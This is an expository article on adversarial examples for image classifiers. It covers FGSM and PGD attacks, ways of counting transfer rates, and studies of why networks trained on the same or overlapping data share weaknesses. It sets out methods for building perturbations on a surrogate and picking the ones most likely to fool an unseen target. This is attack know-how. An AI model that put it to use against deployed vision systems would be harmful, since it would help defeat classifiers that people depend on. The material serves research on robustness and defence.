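# Why neural networks trained on the same dataset share adversarial weaknesses, and what follows for transfer attacks and proof of ownership

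## Adversarial examples and how their transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Usually the input is a photograph and the model is a neural network that classifies images. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), adding a faint pattern to a picture of a panda changed a network's answer from "panda", with 57.7% confidence, to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence.

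The attacker computes such a pattern from one particular network, but it often works against others too. Networks that start from different random weights and train separately tend to fail on many of the same altered inputs. Researchers call this transfer, and Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported it in 2013. It lets an attacker prepare examples on their own model and then try them on a system whose workings they have never seen. It also makes it harder to prove that a rival copied a model, because shared mistakes look like evidence of copying, but models that weren't copied share mistakes too. The measured number of shared mistakes depends a good deal on the counting method.

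### The definition

Write $f(x)$ for the class that a model $f$ assigns to an input $x$, and suppose that this class is correct. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $f$ if

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, describe this as the most common definition. Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Most image experiments use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any colour value. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, so it permits a large change to a few pixels if the others barely change. Budgets in different norms can't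 be compared numerically. The benchmark *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) sets budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 5 for $\ell_2$, both meant to keep changes almost imperceptible.

The definition relies on the assumption that a small $\epsilon$ leaves the true class unchanged, and it includes no measure of human vision. The assumption becomes less reliable as $\epsilon$ grows.

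### Finding one with the gradient

Training lowers a model's loss $L(f(x), y)$, a number that is small when the model gives high probability to the correct label $y$. To do this, it computes the gradient, a list of slopes that show how the loss changes with a small change in each weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes with respect to the pixels. Where a slope is positive, raising that pixel's value slightly raises the loss.

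The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, uses one gradient and one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Every colour value moves by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such tiny changes are enough by starting from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. A perturbation changes the output by $w \cdot \delta$, and setting $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes every term of that sum positive. With $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large even for a small $\epsilon$ if there are many inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.001 and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, the output shifts by about 4.7. Random noise that moves each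 value up or down by the same 8/255 typically shifts it by only about 0.012, because the terms mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common kinds behave linearly enough for the same method to work. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

Where the slope changes along the way, one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

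1. Start at a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient there and move each value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any value is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original, bring it back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection, written $\Pi$.
4. Repeat from the new point.

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

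Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss on the correct label. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker instead decreases the loss for that label. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attack that uses only gradients will rarely do much better.

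An attack that fools one model more often can transfer less well to another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built examples on ResNet-50, a common image network, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A single step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16, a network of a different design, on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported the same pattern and suggested that repeated steps overfit the weights of the network under attack, but did not test that explanation. Whatever the cause, a transfer rate depends on the attack as well as the pair of models, and a low rate may only reflect the choice of attack.

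### Surrogate, target and transfer rate

An attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model, $f_S$, and tries it on a target model, $f_T$. Swapping the two models can change the result, so careful studies report both directions.

Take $N$ inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and let $x_i'$ be the altered versions built on the surrogate. Untargeted transfer counts any wrong answer by the target. Targeted transfer counts only the wrong label $t_i$ that the attacker chose:

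$$\text{untargeted} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_T(x_i') \ne y_i\big], \qquad \text{targeted} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_T(x_i') = t_i\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

These two rates can differ greatly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested 100 photographs on five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Untargeted examples built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 in 78% of cases, but targeted examples made ResNet-152 give the attacker's chosen label in 2%. Katzir and Elovici use "targeted" differently, for cases where the target network repeats the surrogate's wrong label, whether or not anyone chose that label.

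The formulas leave open which $N$ inputs belong in the sum. The strictest answer admits an input only if both models classify the original correctly and the altered version fools the surrogate. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) writes the untargeted rate this way, as a conditional probability:

$$T = P\big[f_T(x') \ne y \;\big|\; f_S(x) = f_T(x) = y,\; f_S(x') \ne y\big].$$

The targeted rate replaces the two inequalities with $f_S(x') = t$ and $f_T(x') = t$. Some earlier work used the joint probability, the share of all inputs that meet all of these conditions. That figure drops when either model is inaccurate or the attack is weak on the surrogate, even if the two models' weaknesses overlap as much as before. The conditional form removes most of these effects. It gives the share of adversarial examples built on the surrogate that also fool the target, which is the plain meaning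 of "transfer rate".

### What moves the number

The budget has the most obvious effect. When Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between two copies of one architecture, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the number of examples that fooled the surrogate by less than 1%, but raised the number that also fooled the target by more than 20%. Early studies mostly used 16/255. According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), recent ones have moved to 8/255 and even 4/255 because 16/255 is now fairly easy for strong attacks. Rates reported in 2018 and 2026 may therefore not be comparable. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against a range of budgets because a comparison at one budget cannot fully show how a model performs.

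Images that the target already misclassifies can also inflate the measured transfer rate, and this error is easier to miss. Kurakin and colleagues reported two rates from one experiment with two Inception v3 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. The attack altered each image in repeated steps towards the class that the surrogate rated least likely. Of the images that the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, 13% also fooled the target. The target misclassified 32% of all 1,000 altered images. Ordinary error probably explains most of the gap. Networks of this kind misclassify about 22% of clean test images, and 13% of the remaining 78% adds about 10 percentage points, which brings the total to about 32%.

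The filter can also raise the measured transfer rate. For FGSM between the same two networks, the rate was 56% under the stricter count and 52% under the looser one, because FGSM often failed on the surrogate and the looser count includes those failures.

Several later studies avoid the problem by restricting which images they count. Liu and colleagues kept only photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measure success only on images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

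Even then, a perturbation may succeed by degrading the image. Any large enough perturbation lowers accuracy, whether or not two models share a weakness, so a success rate means little without a comparison with random noise of the same size. Liu and colleagues made that comparison with Gaussian noise, which fooled the networks much less often than the attacks did and never produced the attacker's chosen label. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the reason for this difference in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They found that the decision boundary, the surface where a model's answer changes, is typically much farther from an input in a random direction than in an adversarial one. A larger perturbation budget makes it more likely that an attack succeeds by degrading the image, which is one reason Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in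 Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, propose 4/255 as the main setting.

A low rate can mislead as well. Some targets resist attack even from an attacker with full access to their weights and gradients, which is called a white-box attack. If few examples of any kind fool such a model, few transferred ones will, however closely its remaining weaknesses match the surrogate's. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore also report a normalised transfer rate:

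$$\text{normalised transfer rate} = \frac{\text{transfer rate from surrogate to target}}{\text{white-box failure rate of the target}}.$$

This is a ratio of two rates rather than a share of examples, so it can exceed 100% if the transferred examples work better than the white-box attack. It becomes unstable when the white-box rate is close to zero.

To compare these choices, suppose an attacker takes 100 images that the surrogate classifies correctly and alters each one so that the surrogate misclassifies it. The target misclassifies 10 of the original images. After the alterations, it misclassifies those 10 and 27 more, for a total of 37. A direct white-box attack on the target, with the same budget, succeeds on 45 of the 90 images that the target originally classified correctly.

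| How one counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every wrong answer on an altered image | 37 ÷ 100 | 37% |
| Only images the target first had right | 27 ÷ 90 | 30% |
| The 30% rate divided by the white-box rate | 30% ÷ 50% | 60% |

The 30% is the strict transfer rate. If random noise of the same size flips 3 of the 90 images, about 3 of those 30 percentage points can be explained without a shared weakness. The 60% is useful for comparing this target with a more or less robust one. The 37% combines errors caused by the attack with errors the target would have made anyway.

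Measured transfer rates also depend on the choice of images and surrogates. Katzir and Elovici built 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST digits and tried them on 100 target networks. The untargeted transfer rate had a standard deviation of 0.02 among examples from the same digit, compared with 0.18 among all examples, so a researcher learns little more from a hundred variants of one image than from one. Mamede and colleagues tested 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces against one another. Averaged over surrogates, the success rate was 7.21% for one attack and 19.52% for another. When they instead counted an image as a success if either attack worked with any eligible surrogate, the rate was 64.48%, even though they excluded surrogates that had the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. That rate is an upper bound, since a real attacker would not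 know in advance which surrogate to use for each image, while the averages understate what a lucky or persistent attacker could do.

### Examples, distribution and task

Researchers often write that adversarial examples transfer between models "trained on the same data", a phrase that covers several situations. Suppose two models learn to tell cats from dogs. They may share the same training examples, such as one set of 50,000 photographs. They may share only the distribution, as when someone shuffles the photographs and gives each model a different half, with the same mix of cameras, breeds and labelling habits in both. Or they may share only the task, as when one model learns from owners' phone pictures and the other from an animal shelter's archive, which other people collected in a different way.

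Models trained on the same examples normally also share a data distribution and a task, so a high transfer rate between them could come from any of the three. Much of the evidence has this limit. The two Inception networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and so were the five networks of Liu and colleagues. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to remove the shared examples and then the shared distribution, while keeping the architecture and the attack fixed.

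Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service whose training data they did not know and whose labels differed from ImageNet's. There, 57% of the targeted examples built on VGG-16 received labels unrelated to the picture. This shows that an attack can succeed even when the attacker doesn't know the target's training data. It doesn't show that a shared task is enough for transfer, because the service may have been trained on some of the same photographs as VGG-16.

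Training data can also overlap only partly, or only in pretraining, an earlier round of learning on a large general dataset. Mamede and colleagues trained some detectors on a single family of face manipulation and others on all four families, so certain pairs shared some of their examples. Each detector had also been pretrained on either ImageNet or a face-recognition collection. Two models can have entirely separate final training sets and still share every pretraining image. "Independently trained" usually means that a model starts from its own random weights and has no access to another model's weights or outputs, so two independently trained models may still have learned from exactly the same examples.

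## What separately trained models have in common when they fail

Two networks trained on the same dataset can still differ in their random starting weights, the order in which they saw the examples, and their architecture. Comparing such networks shows how much of a network's adversarial weakness survives retraining on the same data. Much of it does, but the amount varies greatly from one image to the next.

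### Many directions at one input

A single adversarial example shows one direction in which an input can be moved out of its correct class. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues tried to count the adversarial directions at one input and see how many also work on a second network. They looked for directions at right angles to one another, because two perturbations that point almost the same way exploit nearly the same weakness.

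Their method starts from $g$, the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the input. A small perturbation $r$ raises the loss by about $g \cdot r$. Suppose the loss must rise by $\gamma$ before the answer changes, and the perturbation budget is $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. A perturbation of full length then succeeds if the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\|g\|}.$$

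When several directions are perpendicular to one another, the squares of their cosines with the gradient $g$ add up to at most 1, so no more than $1/\alpha^2$ of them can have a cosine of at least $\alpha$. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this many always exist if the input has enough dimensions. For example, if a fifth of the gradient direction's effect is enough to change the answer, there are 25 perpendicular directions that each change it, all about 78 degrees from the gradient. Because an attacker doesn't know $\gamma$ in advance, Tramèr and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the most misclassified perturbations.

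"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" first tested two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, using a shallower one as the surrogate and a deeper one as the target. On average, 44.28 perpendicular perturbations fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. This is the source of the often-repeated figure of 25 dimensions for the shared space, out of 784 in the input space. A random perturbation from the space spanned by these directions fooled the surrogate in 99% of cases and the target in 89%, so the adversarial examples form a broad region rather than isolated points.

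The figure of 25 is specific to that pair of networks, however. With two convolutional networks, the kind more common for images, there were on average 15.18 directions on the surrogate, and only 2.24 of them transferred. Random combinations still fooled the target 63% of the time.

These experiments allowed large perturbations. An $\ell_2$ length of 5 is enough to change every pixel of an MNIST digit by 18% of its range. When Tramèr and colleagues moved in a straight line from a digit towards the nearest digit of another class, a simple linear classifier changed its answer after a distance of about 4. Some of the perturbations may therefore have visibly altered the digits.

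The count itself is also flawed. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so Tramèr and colleagues clipped their perturbed images, moving any value outside that range to the nearest limit. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping changes a perturbation's direction. In its check of 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped perturbations was still exactly perpendicular. A count of directions that are not perpendicular doesn't give the dimension of a space, so "25-dimensional" shouldn't be taken literally. The 89% success rate of random combinations doesn't depend on the count and remains good evidence of a large shared region.

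Paiton and colleagues replaced the method with a search that enforces both conditions at once. It finds the closest misclassified input, then the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on, while staying within the allowed pixel range. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the search reached its limit of 50 directions for all 100 images tested. On MNIST it found fewer than 30 for more than 95% of images, which makes the earlier average of 44 look too high, though the networks and budgets differed. Each count comes from a single network, so the results confirm that a network has many adversarial directions at an ordinary image but don't show how many of them a second network shares.

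### The distance between two boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the overlap as a distance. Pick an input $x$ and a direction $v$, and walk along $v$ until the model changes its answer. Call the distance covered $d(f, x, v)$. For two models, the gap between their decision boundaries in that direction is

$$\big|\,d(f_1, x, v) - d(f_2, x, v)\,\big|.$$

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" measured the distance between the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, which draw boundaries in quite different ways. It measured from each input in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random point that the model puts in another class. For most pairs of models, and in all three directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance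 from the input to the boundary of the surrogate, the model used to craft the attack. The models' boundaries were therefore in roughly the same place even in directions that no attacker would choose.

In the adversarial direction, the undefended neural network changed its answer after an average distance of 1.64, and the average gap between its boundary and the other model's was 0.32. An attacker who goes a little past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too, and a budget of 5 is much more than this requires. When the target had gone through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples to resist them, the gap grew to 0.63, but the distance and the gap together were still less than half the budget.

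These distances between two models' decision boundaries are averages over a test set, so the boundaries can be far apart at some inputs even when the average is small. The boundaries don't have to be close at all, since Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models.

### One hundred retrained networks

Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained one convolutional network on MNIST as the surrogate and 100 more as targets, all with the same architecture, training method and data, so that only the random start differed. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19, a deeper network.

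| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Source images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Adversarial examples per image | 100 | 100 |
| Mean untargeted transfer rate | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Mean targeted transfer rate (same wrong label) | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation among examples from one image | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation among all examples | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The MNIST rates are very low for networks that are effectively repeats of one another, partly because of the attack used. Katzir and Elovici used a version of HopSkipJump, which moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and stops very close to it. If two networks' boundaries differ even slightly, an example that barely crosses one is unlikely to cross the other.

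Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, saw the same thing with two other attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. Those examples hardly transferred between CIFAR-10 networks, and didn't transfer even to a checkpoint of the surrogate saved after 80 of its 100 passes through the training data. The 0.08 therefore measures how closely two networks' decision boundaries coincide. It is a poor guide to how often a stronger perturbation would fool both networks. FGSM, for example, reached a transfer rate of 56% between the two Inception networks that Kurakin and colleagues tested.

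Katzir and Elovici then tested how much the choice of surrogate matters. They trained two VGG-19 surrogates that differed only in their random start, attacked the same 100 images on each with the same settings, and checked whether matching examples had the same result on each of the 100 targets. The results agreed in 80% of cases for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted. Most of that agreement came from examples that fooled no target. Without them, agreement fell to 27% and 14%.

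Together, the two untargeted figures imply that about 73% of the examples fooled none of the 100 targets, whichever surrogate they came from. The mean transfer rate in this experiment was therefore at most 27%, compared with 36% in the previous experiment, which used a different random draw of 100 images. A hundred images are evidently too few to estimate a transfer rate precisely.

The surrogates' starting weights probably don't explain all of the disagreement, although Katzir and Elovici attributed it entirely to them. Matching examples started from the same image, but the attack found a different perturbation on each surrogate, and different perturbations of one CIFAR-10 image can have different results even when they come from the same surrogate. Separating the two effects would require comparing two examples built on one surrogate.

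### Why the image matters more than the perturbation

The standard deviations in the table show that the transfer rate on MNIST depended almost entirely on the digit. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had a larger effect than it did on MNIST, but the image still had the largest.

Katzir and Elovici's account of how training places a decision boundary suggests a reason. Where there are many training examples, they fix the boundary's position, so every retrained network puts it in much the same place. Where examples are sparse, the boundary's position depends largely on the random initial weights, which training barely corrects. If an image lies close to a boundary fixed by the data, almost any perturbation that fools the surrogate will cross that boundary in the targets too. If the nearest boundary instead depends on the surrogate's initial weights, a hundred perturbations can cross it without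 fooling the targets.

Other measurements are consistent with this. Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks from five random initializations and found that the distance to the decision boundary varied less across networks for the same image than across images for the same network. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, compared 48 ImageNet models on 100 photographs that all of them classified correctly. For each photograph, they took the attack direction found on one model and measured how far they had to move the photograph along it to fool another. Photographs that needed a large perturbation under one attack tended to need a large one under the others.

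The random start can still move a boundary enough to matter. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks on certified robustness, which counts only inputs for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget can succeed. Across ten random starts, the standard deviation was 28.8%, and the best and worst networks were 83% apart. An earlier study of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet had found a standard deviation of 0.1% across 50 starts. Two networks with the same test accuracy may therefore not be equally easy to fool. The large variation in certified robustness need not contradict the steadier distances that Paiton and colleagues measured. If many images lie at almost exactly the budget's distance from the boundary, a small shift in the boundary can move a large share of them across that limit.

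Which adversarial examples transfer also depends on the kind of model they target. When Katzir and Elovici tried their MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees, the mean transfer rate was 0.74, compared with 0.08 on retrained networks. The correlation between an example's success on the forests and on the networks was only 0.24. The high transfer rate may reflect how fragile the forests were, since random noise of the same size might have fooled many of them too. The low correlation is more informative because it shows that the examples most likely to fool retrained networks were often not the ones most likely to fool forests.

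Katzir and Elovici concluded from this variation that an attacker can't practically predict whether a given example will transfer. Later work that Elovici co-wrote weakened that conclusion. In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) built examples on one surrogate, tried them on several others, and ranked each example by how many it fooled. Choosing the highest-ranked examples raised the transfer rate from about 20%, the rate for a random choice, to nearly the highest rate possible, and in some settings to 100%. The attacker still has no guarantee that any one example will transfer, but if some images are easy to attack on most networks, a few extra surrogates are enough to find them.

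### The same mistake or a different one

Two models can both misclassify an altered picture of a cat but make different mistakes, with one labeling it a dog and the other a frog. Waseda and colleagues sorted the examples that the strict transfer rate counts by whether the target gave the correct label, repeated the surrogate's wrong label (a "same mistake") or chose another wrong label (a "different mistake").

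One test on CIFAR-10 used ten-step PGD to attack ResNet-18, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class for each image, with VGG-16 as the target model for transfer. The attack changed ResNet-18's prediction on 4,586 of 5,000 images.

| VGG-16's answer on the altered image | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,910 | 85.3% |
| Same wrong class as ResNet-18 | 426 | 9.3% |
| Another wrong class | 250 | 5.5% |

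VGG-16 was rarely fooled, but when it was, it gave the same wrong label as ResNet-18 in 63% of cases. Picking at random among the nine wrong classes would have produced a match in 11% of cases. This much agreement is hard to explain if the perturbation merely damages the image.

The pattern was consistent across CIFAR-10, STL-10 (larger photographs, also in ten classes) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). The more often a target was fooled, the more often it made the same mistake, with a correlation above 0.99. Waseda and colleagues also used the boundary gap that Tramèr and colleagues defined, and found that targets made the same mistake more often as the gap shrank.

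Agreement by chance is much less likely when there are more classes. The supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* describes a test on photographs of 100 types of aircraft, where a fooled target would match the surrogate's wrong label about 1% of the time by chance. Under three targeted attacks, a fooled target matched the surrogate's wrong label between 6.0% and 9.8% of the time. Untargeted attacks, which push the surrogate toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, often led both networks to the same wrong type. When the two networks chose different wrong types under these attacks, the types often came from the same manufacturer.

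Different mistakes were always common enough to matter. Waseda and colleagues trained some pairs of networks from the same initial weights, so they differed only in the order of the examples and in random choices made during training. On STL-10, a one-step targeted attack still led these pairs to different mistakes in about 20% of cases. Larger perturbations caused more shared mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

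An attacker with access to both networks can easily exploit their differences. Waseda and colleagues searched for a single perturbation that would make two networks predict two different wrong classes, each chosen at random. They succeeded on 92.0% of CIFAR-10 images for two ResNet-18 networks with the same initial weights, and on 99.2% for two such VGG-16 networks. Even networks that start from the same weights therefore have many adversarial directions that affect each of them differently. Waseda and colleagues explain both shared and differing mistakes by the patterns that networks learn from the data and how heavily each network relies on them.

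### How early the shared directions appear

*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) found signs that networks share weaknesses after a single training step. This suggests that the sharing doesn't only develop gradually, as networks learn the same things about the data.

BenShmuel trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and, after every training step, measured the angle between their adversarial directions on 100 test images. Before training, the angle was close to 90 degrees, as expected for unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Among 100,000 random pairs of vectors in that space, the smallest angle was 85.29 degrees. For two fully connected networks, the average angle fell below 40 degrees after one step on a batch of 128 images. If the adversarial direction is the gradient, an angle below 40 degrees means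 a gradient alignment (the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients) above 0.76. Both networks' accuracy was still 50%, no better than chance. It began to improve at the third step for one network and at the tenth for the other.

The two networks saw the data in different orders, so in the first steps they had learned from entirely different images drawn from the same distribution.

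BenShmuel's explanation concerns the first layer of a fully connected network, where the first update to each unit's weights is a weighted sum of the images in the batch. Photographs resemble one another far more than random vectors do, partly because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so these sums are likely to point in similar directions. BenShmuel measured average angles of 73 to 76 degrees between the updates, both within one network and between two networks trained on different batches. If the updates are large compared with the initial weights, both networks end up with similar first-layer weights, and the adversarial direction tends to align with those weights. The effect was strongest with Adam, a common training method whose first step is large, and weaker with plain gradient descent unless the learning rate was high.

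BenShmuel converted every angle above 90 degrees into its supplement, so 150 degrees became 30. Two exactly opposite directions would therefore count as perfectly aligned, even though a step that raises one network's loss would lower the other's. The experiment shows that the directions lie along nearly the same line, but it doesn't show how many adversarial examples would transfer.

Early alignment may also have a lasting effect. BenShmuel trained two pairs of convolutional networks to tell aeroplanes from cars, one pair with a learning rate of 0.01 and the other with 0.0001. Both pairs reached about the same accuracy, but the final angle between the two networks' adversarial directions differed greatly between the pairs. The overlap between two networks can therefore depend on training settings even when accuracy is about the same. This doesn't prove that the first steps were responsible,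 because the learning rate affects the whole course of training.

### Larger and more varied models

Much of this work used small networks on small images, but larger and more varied systems show a similarly uneven overlap. Maho and colleagues compared 48 ImageNet models, including several that use attention. Adversarial examples usually transferred well between similar architectures, but those built on ConViT also transferred exceptionally well to Twins, a very different design. The surrogate that worked best overall against a given target was the best choice for only about 60% of images on average.

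Mamede and colleagues tested 60 detectors of manipulated faces in 2026 and found that the overlap in failures depended on which of two attacks they used. One attack's success was most closely tied to whether the surrogate and target had exactly the same architecture, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for the other. With both attacks, the images a target failed on varied with the surrogate, so a detector that withstood the examples made with one surrogate could still fail on many of the same images when the examples were made with another.

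## How much of the shared weakness comes from the training data

Networks retrained on the same dataset keep many of the same adversarial weaknesses, but they usually share an architecture and a training method too. Several experiments have tried to isolate the effect of the data.

### Two halves of one dataset

The first test of this kind dates from the discovery of transfer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 training images of MNIST into two disjoint halves. They trained two networks on the first half, a small one with two hidden layers of 100 units each and a larger one with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They trained a third network, with the same architecture as the small one, on the second half. All three misclassified about 2% of the test images.

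For each test image, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled one network, then tried the result on the other two. They measured the size of a perturbation as the root-mean-square (rms) change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it averaged about 0.06. Such a perturbation barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, so they also enlarged each one to a size of 0.1 without changing its direction:

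$$x'' = x + 0.1\,\frac{x' - x}{\mathrm{rms}(x' - x)}.$$

| Surrogate | Target | Smallest perturbation | Enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, first half | Large, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| Small, first half | Small, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| Large, first half | Small, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
| Large, first half | Small, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| Small, second half | Small, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
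| Small, second half | Large, first half | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | All three | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

When the small first-half network was the surrogate, its adversarial examples produced a 26.2% error rate in the target trained on the same images and 5.9% in the second-half target, even though the second-half target had the same architecture as the surrogate. When the large network was the surrogate, the error rates were nearly equal, at 6.25% for the target that shared its training images and 5.1% for the one that didn't. With larger perturbations, those rates rose to 96% and 22%.

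This asymmetry most likely comes from the size of the perturbations, which averaged 0.062 when built on the small network and 0.059 when built on the large one. Even a difference that small can matter for examples that stop right at a boundary. Szegedy and colleagues also compared two networks trained on all of MNIST. There the larger network needed the larger perturbations (0.065 against 0.058), and its examples fooled the smaller network 20.3% of the time, against 6.6% in the other direction. In both pairs, the network with the larger perturbations was the better surrogate, whether it was the bigger network or the smaller one. When every perturbation has a size of 0.1, the two first-half networks fool each other almost equally often.

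Subtracting the noise rate from each adversarial rate leaves the part that a shared weakness has to explain. With noise of size 0.06, the second-half network misclassified 2.4% of images, hardly more than its error on clean images, so a rate of 5.1% is only 2.7 points above the baseline. At 0.1 the baseline is still below 3%, so nearly all of the 22% and 43% is due to the adversarial perturbations. Networks with no training images in common therefore share weaknesses. After the noise rate is subtracted, the enlarged examples from the large network kept about a fifth of their success when the target was trained on the other half, and those from the small network kept about two-fifths. These fractions would change with the size of the perturbation, because the same-half rates are close to 100% and can't rise much further.

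The experiment has a gap, however, because Szegedy and colleagues trained only one network of each kind and never trained a second small network on the first half from a new random start. Transfer rates can differ a lot between pairs of networks for reasons other than data. For example, the enlarged examples from the second-half network fooled the large first-half network 50% of the time but the small one only 27%, although neither shared any training images with the second-half network.

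Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, took five disjoint sets of 10,000 MNIST images and trained one model on each set with each of five learning methods. At least 49% of the adversarial examples transferred between neural networks, and more than 94% transferred between logistic regressions. The perturbation limit was 0.3 for both, nearly a third of the full pixel range, and they did not compare the attack with random noise. No two models of the same type were trained on the same images, so the results show that transfer doesn't require shared examples but not how much shared examples would add.

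For logistic regression it is easy to see why different examples lead to the same weakness. If the model gives probability $p$ to the class labelled 1, the gradient of its loss with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = (p - y)\,w,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $y$ is the label, 0 or 1. Every adversarial direction found with this gradient comes straight from the weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s, which learned similar weights. Given enough examples from one distribution, two such models approach the same solution. Neural networks can fit the same data in many different ways, so nothing guarantees that their gradients will agree as closely.

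### Sharing some of the examples

An attacker who gathers images from public sources may collect only some of the target's training examples. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) varied this overlap from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, and also varied how many classes the surrogate and the target shared. Each network learned half of a dataset's classes from half of its images, so the training sets stayed the same size as the overlap grew. Richards and colleagues trained every pair from scratch, repeated each combination five times, and measured an attack's success by the drop in the target's accuracy on the shared classes.

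| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared examples | Correlation of success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet each contain small photographs in 100 classes, though Mini-ImageNet's are somewhat larger. On both datasets, attacks worked better when the networks shared more training examples, but on CIFAR-10 they worked worse as the overlap increased.

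The sign change may not mean much. If Richards and colleagues computed each correlation over the average results for the combinations, there were at most 25 points per dataset, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.40 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The 0.32 would not pass that test, and the −0.43 barely would. A correlation also measures how regularly success rises with overlap, not how much it rises, so the increases behind the 0.81 and 0.82 could be large or small.

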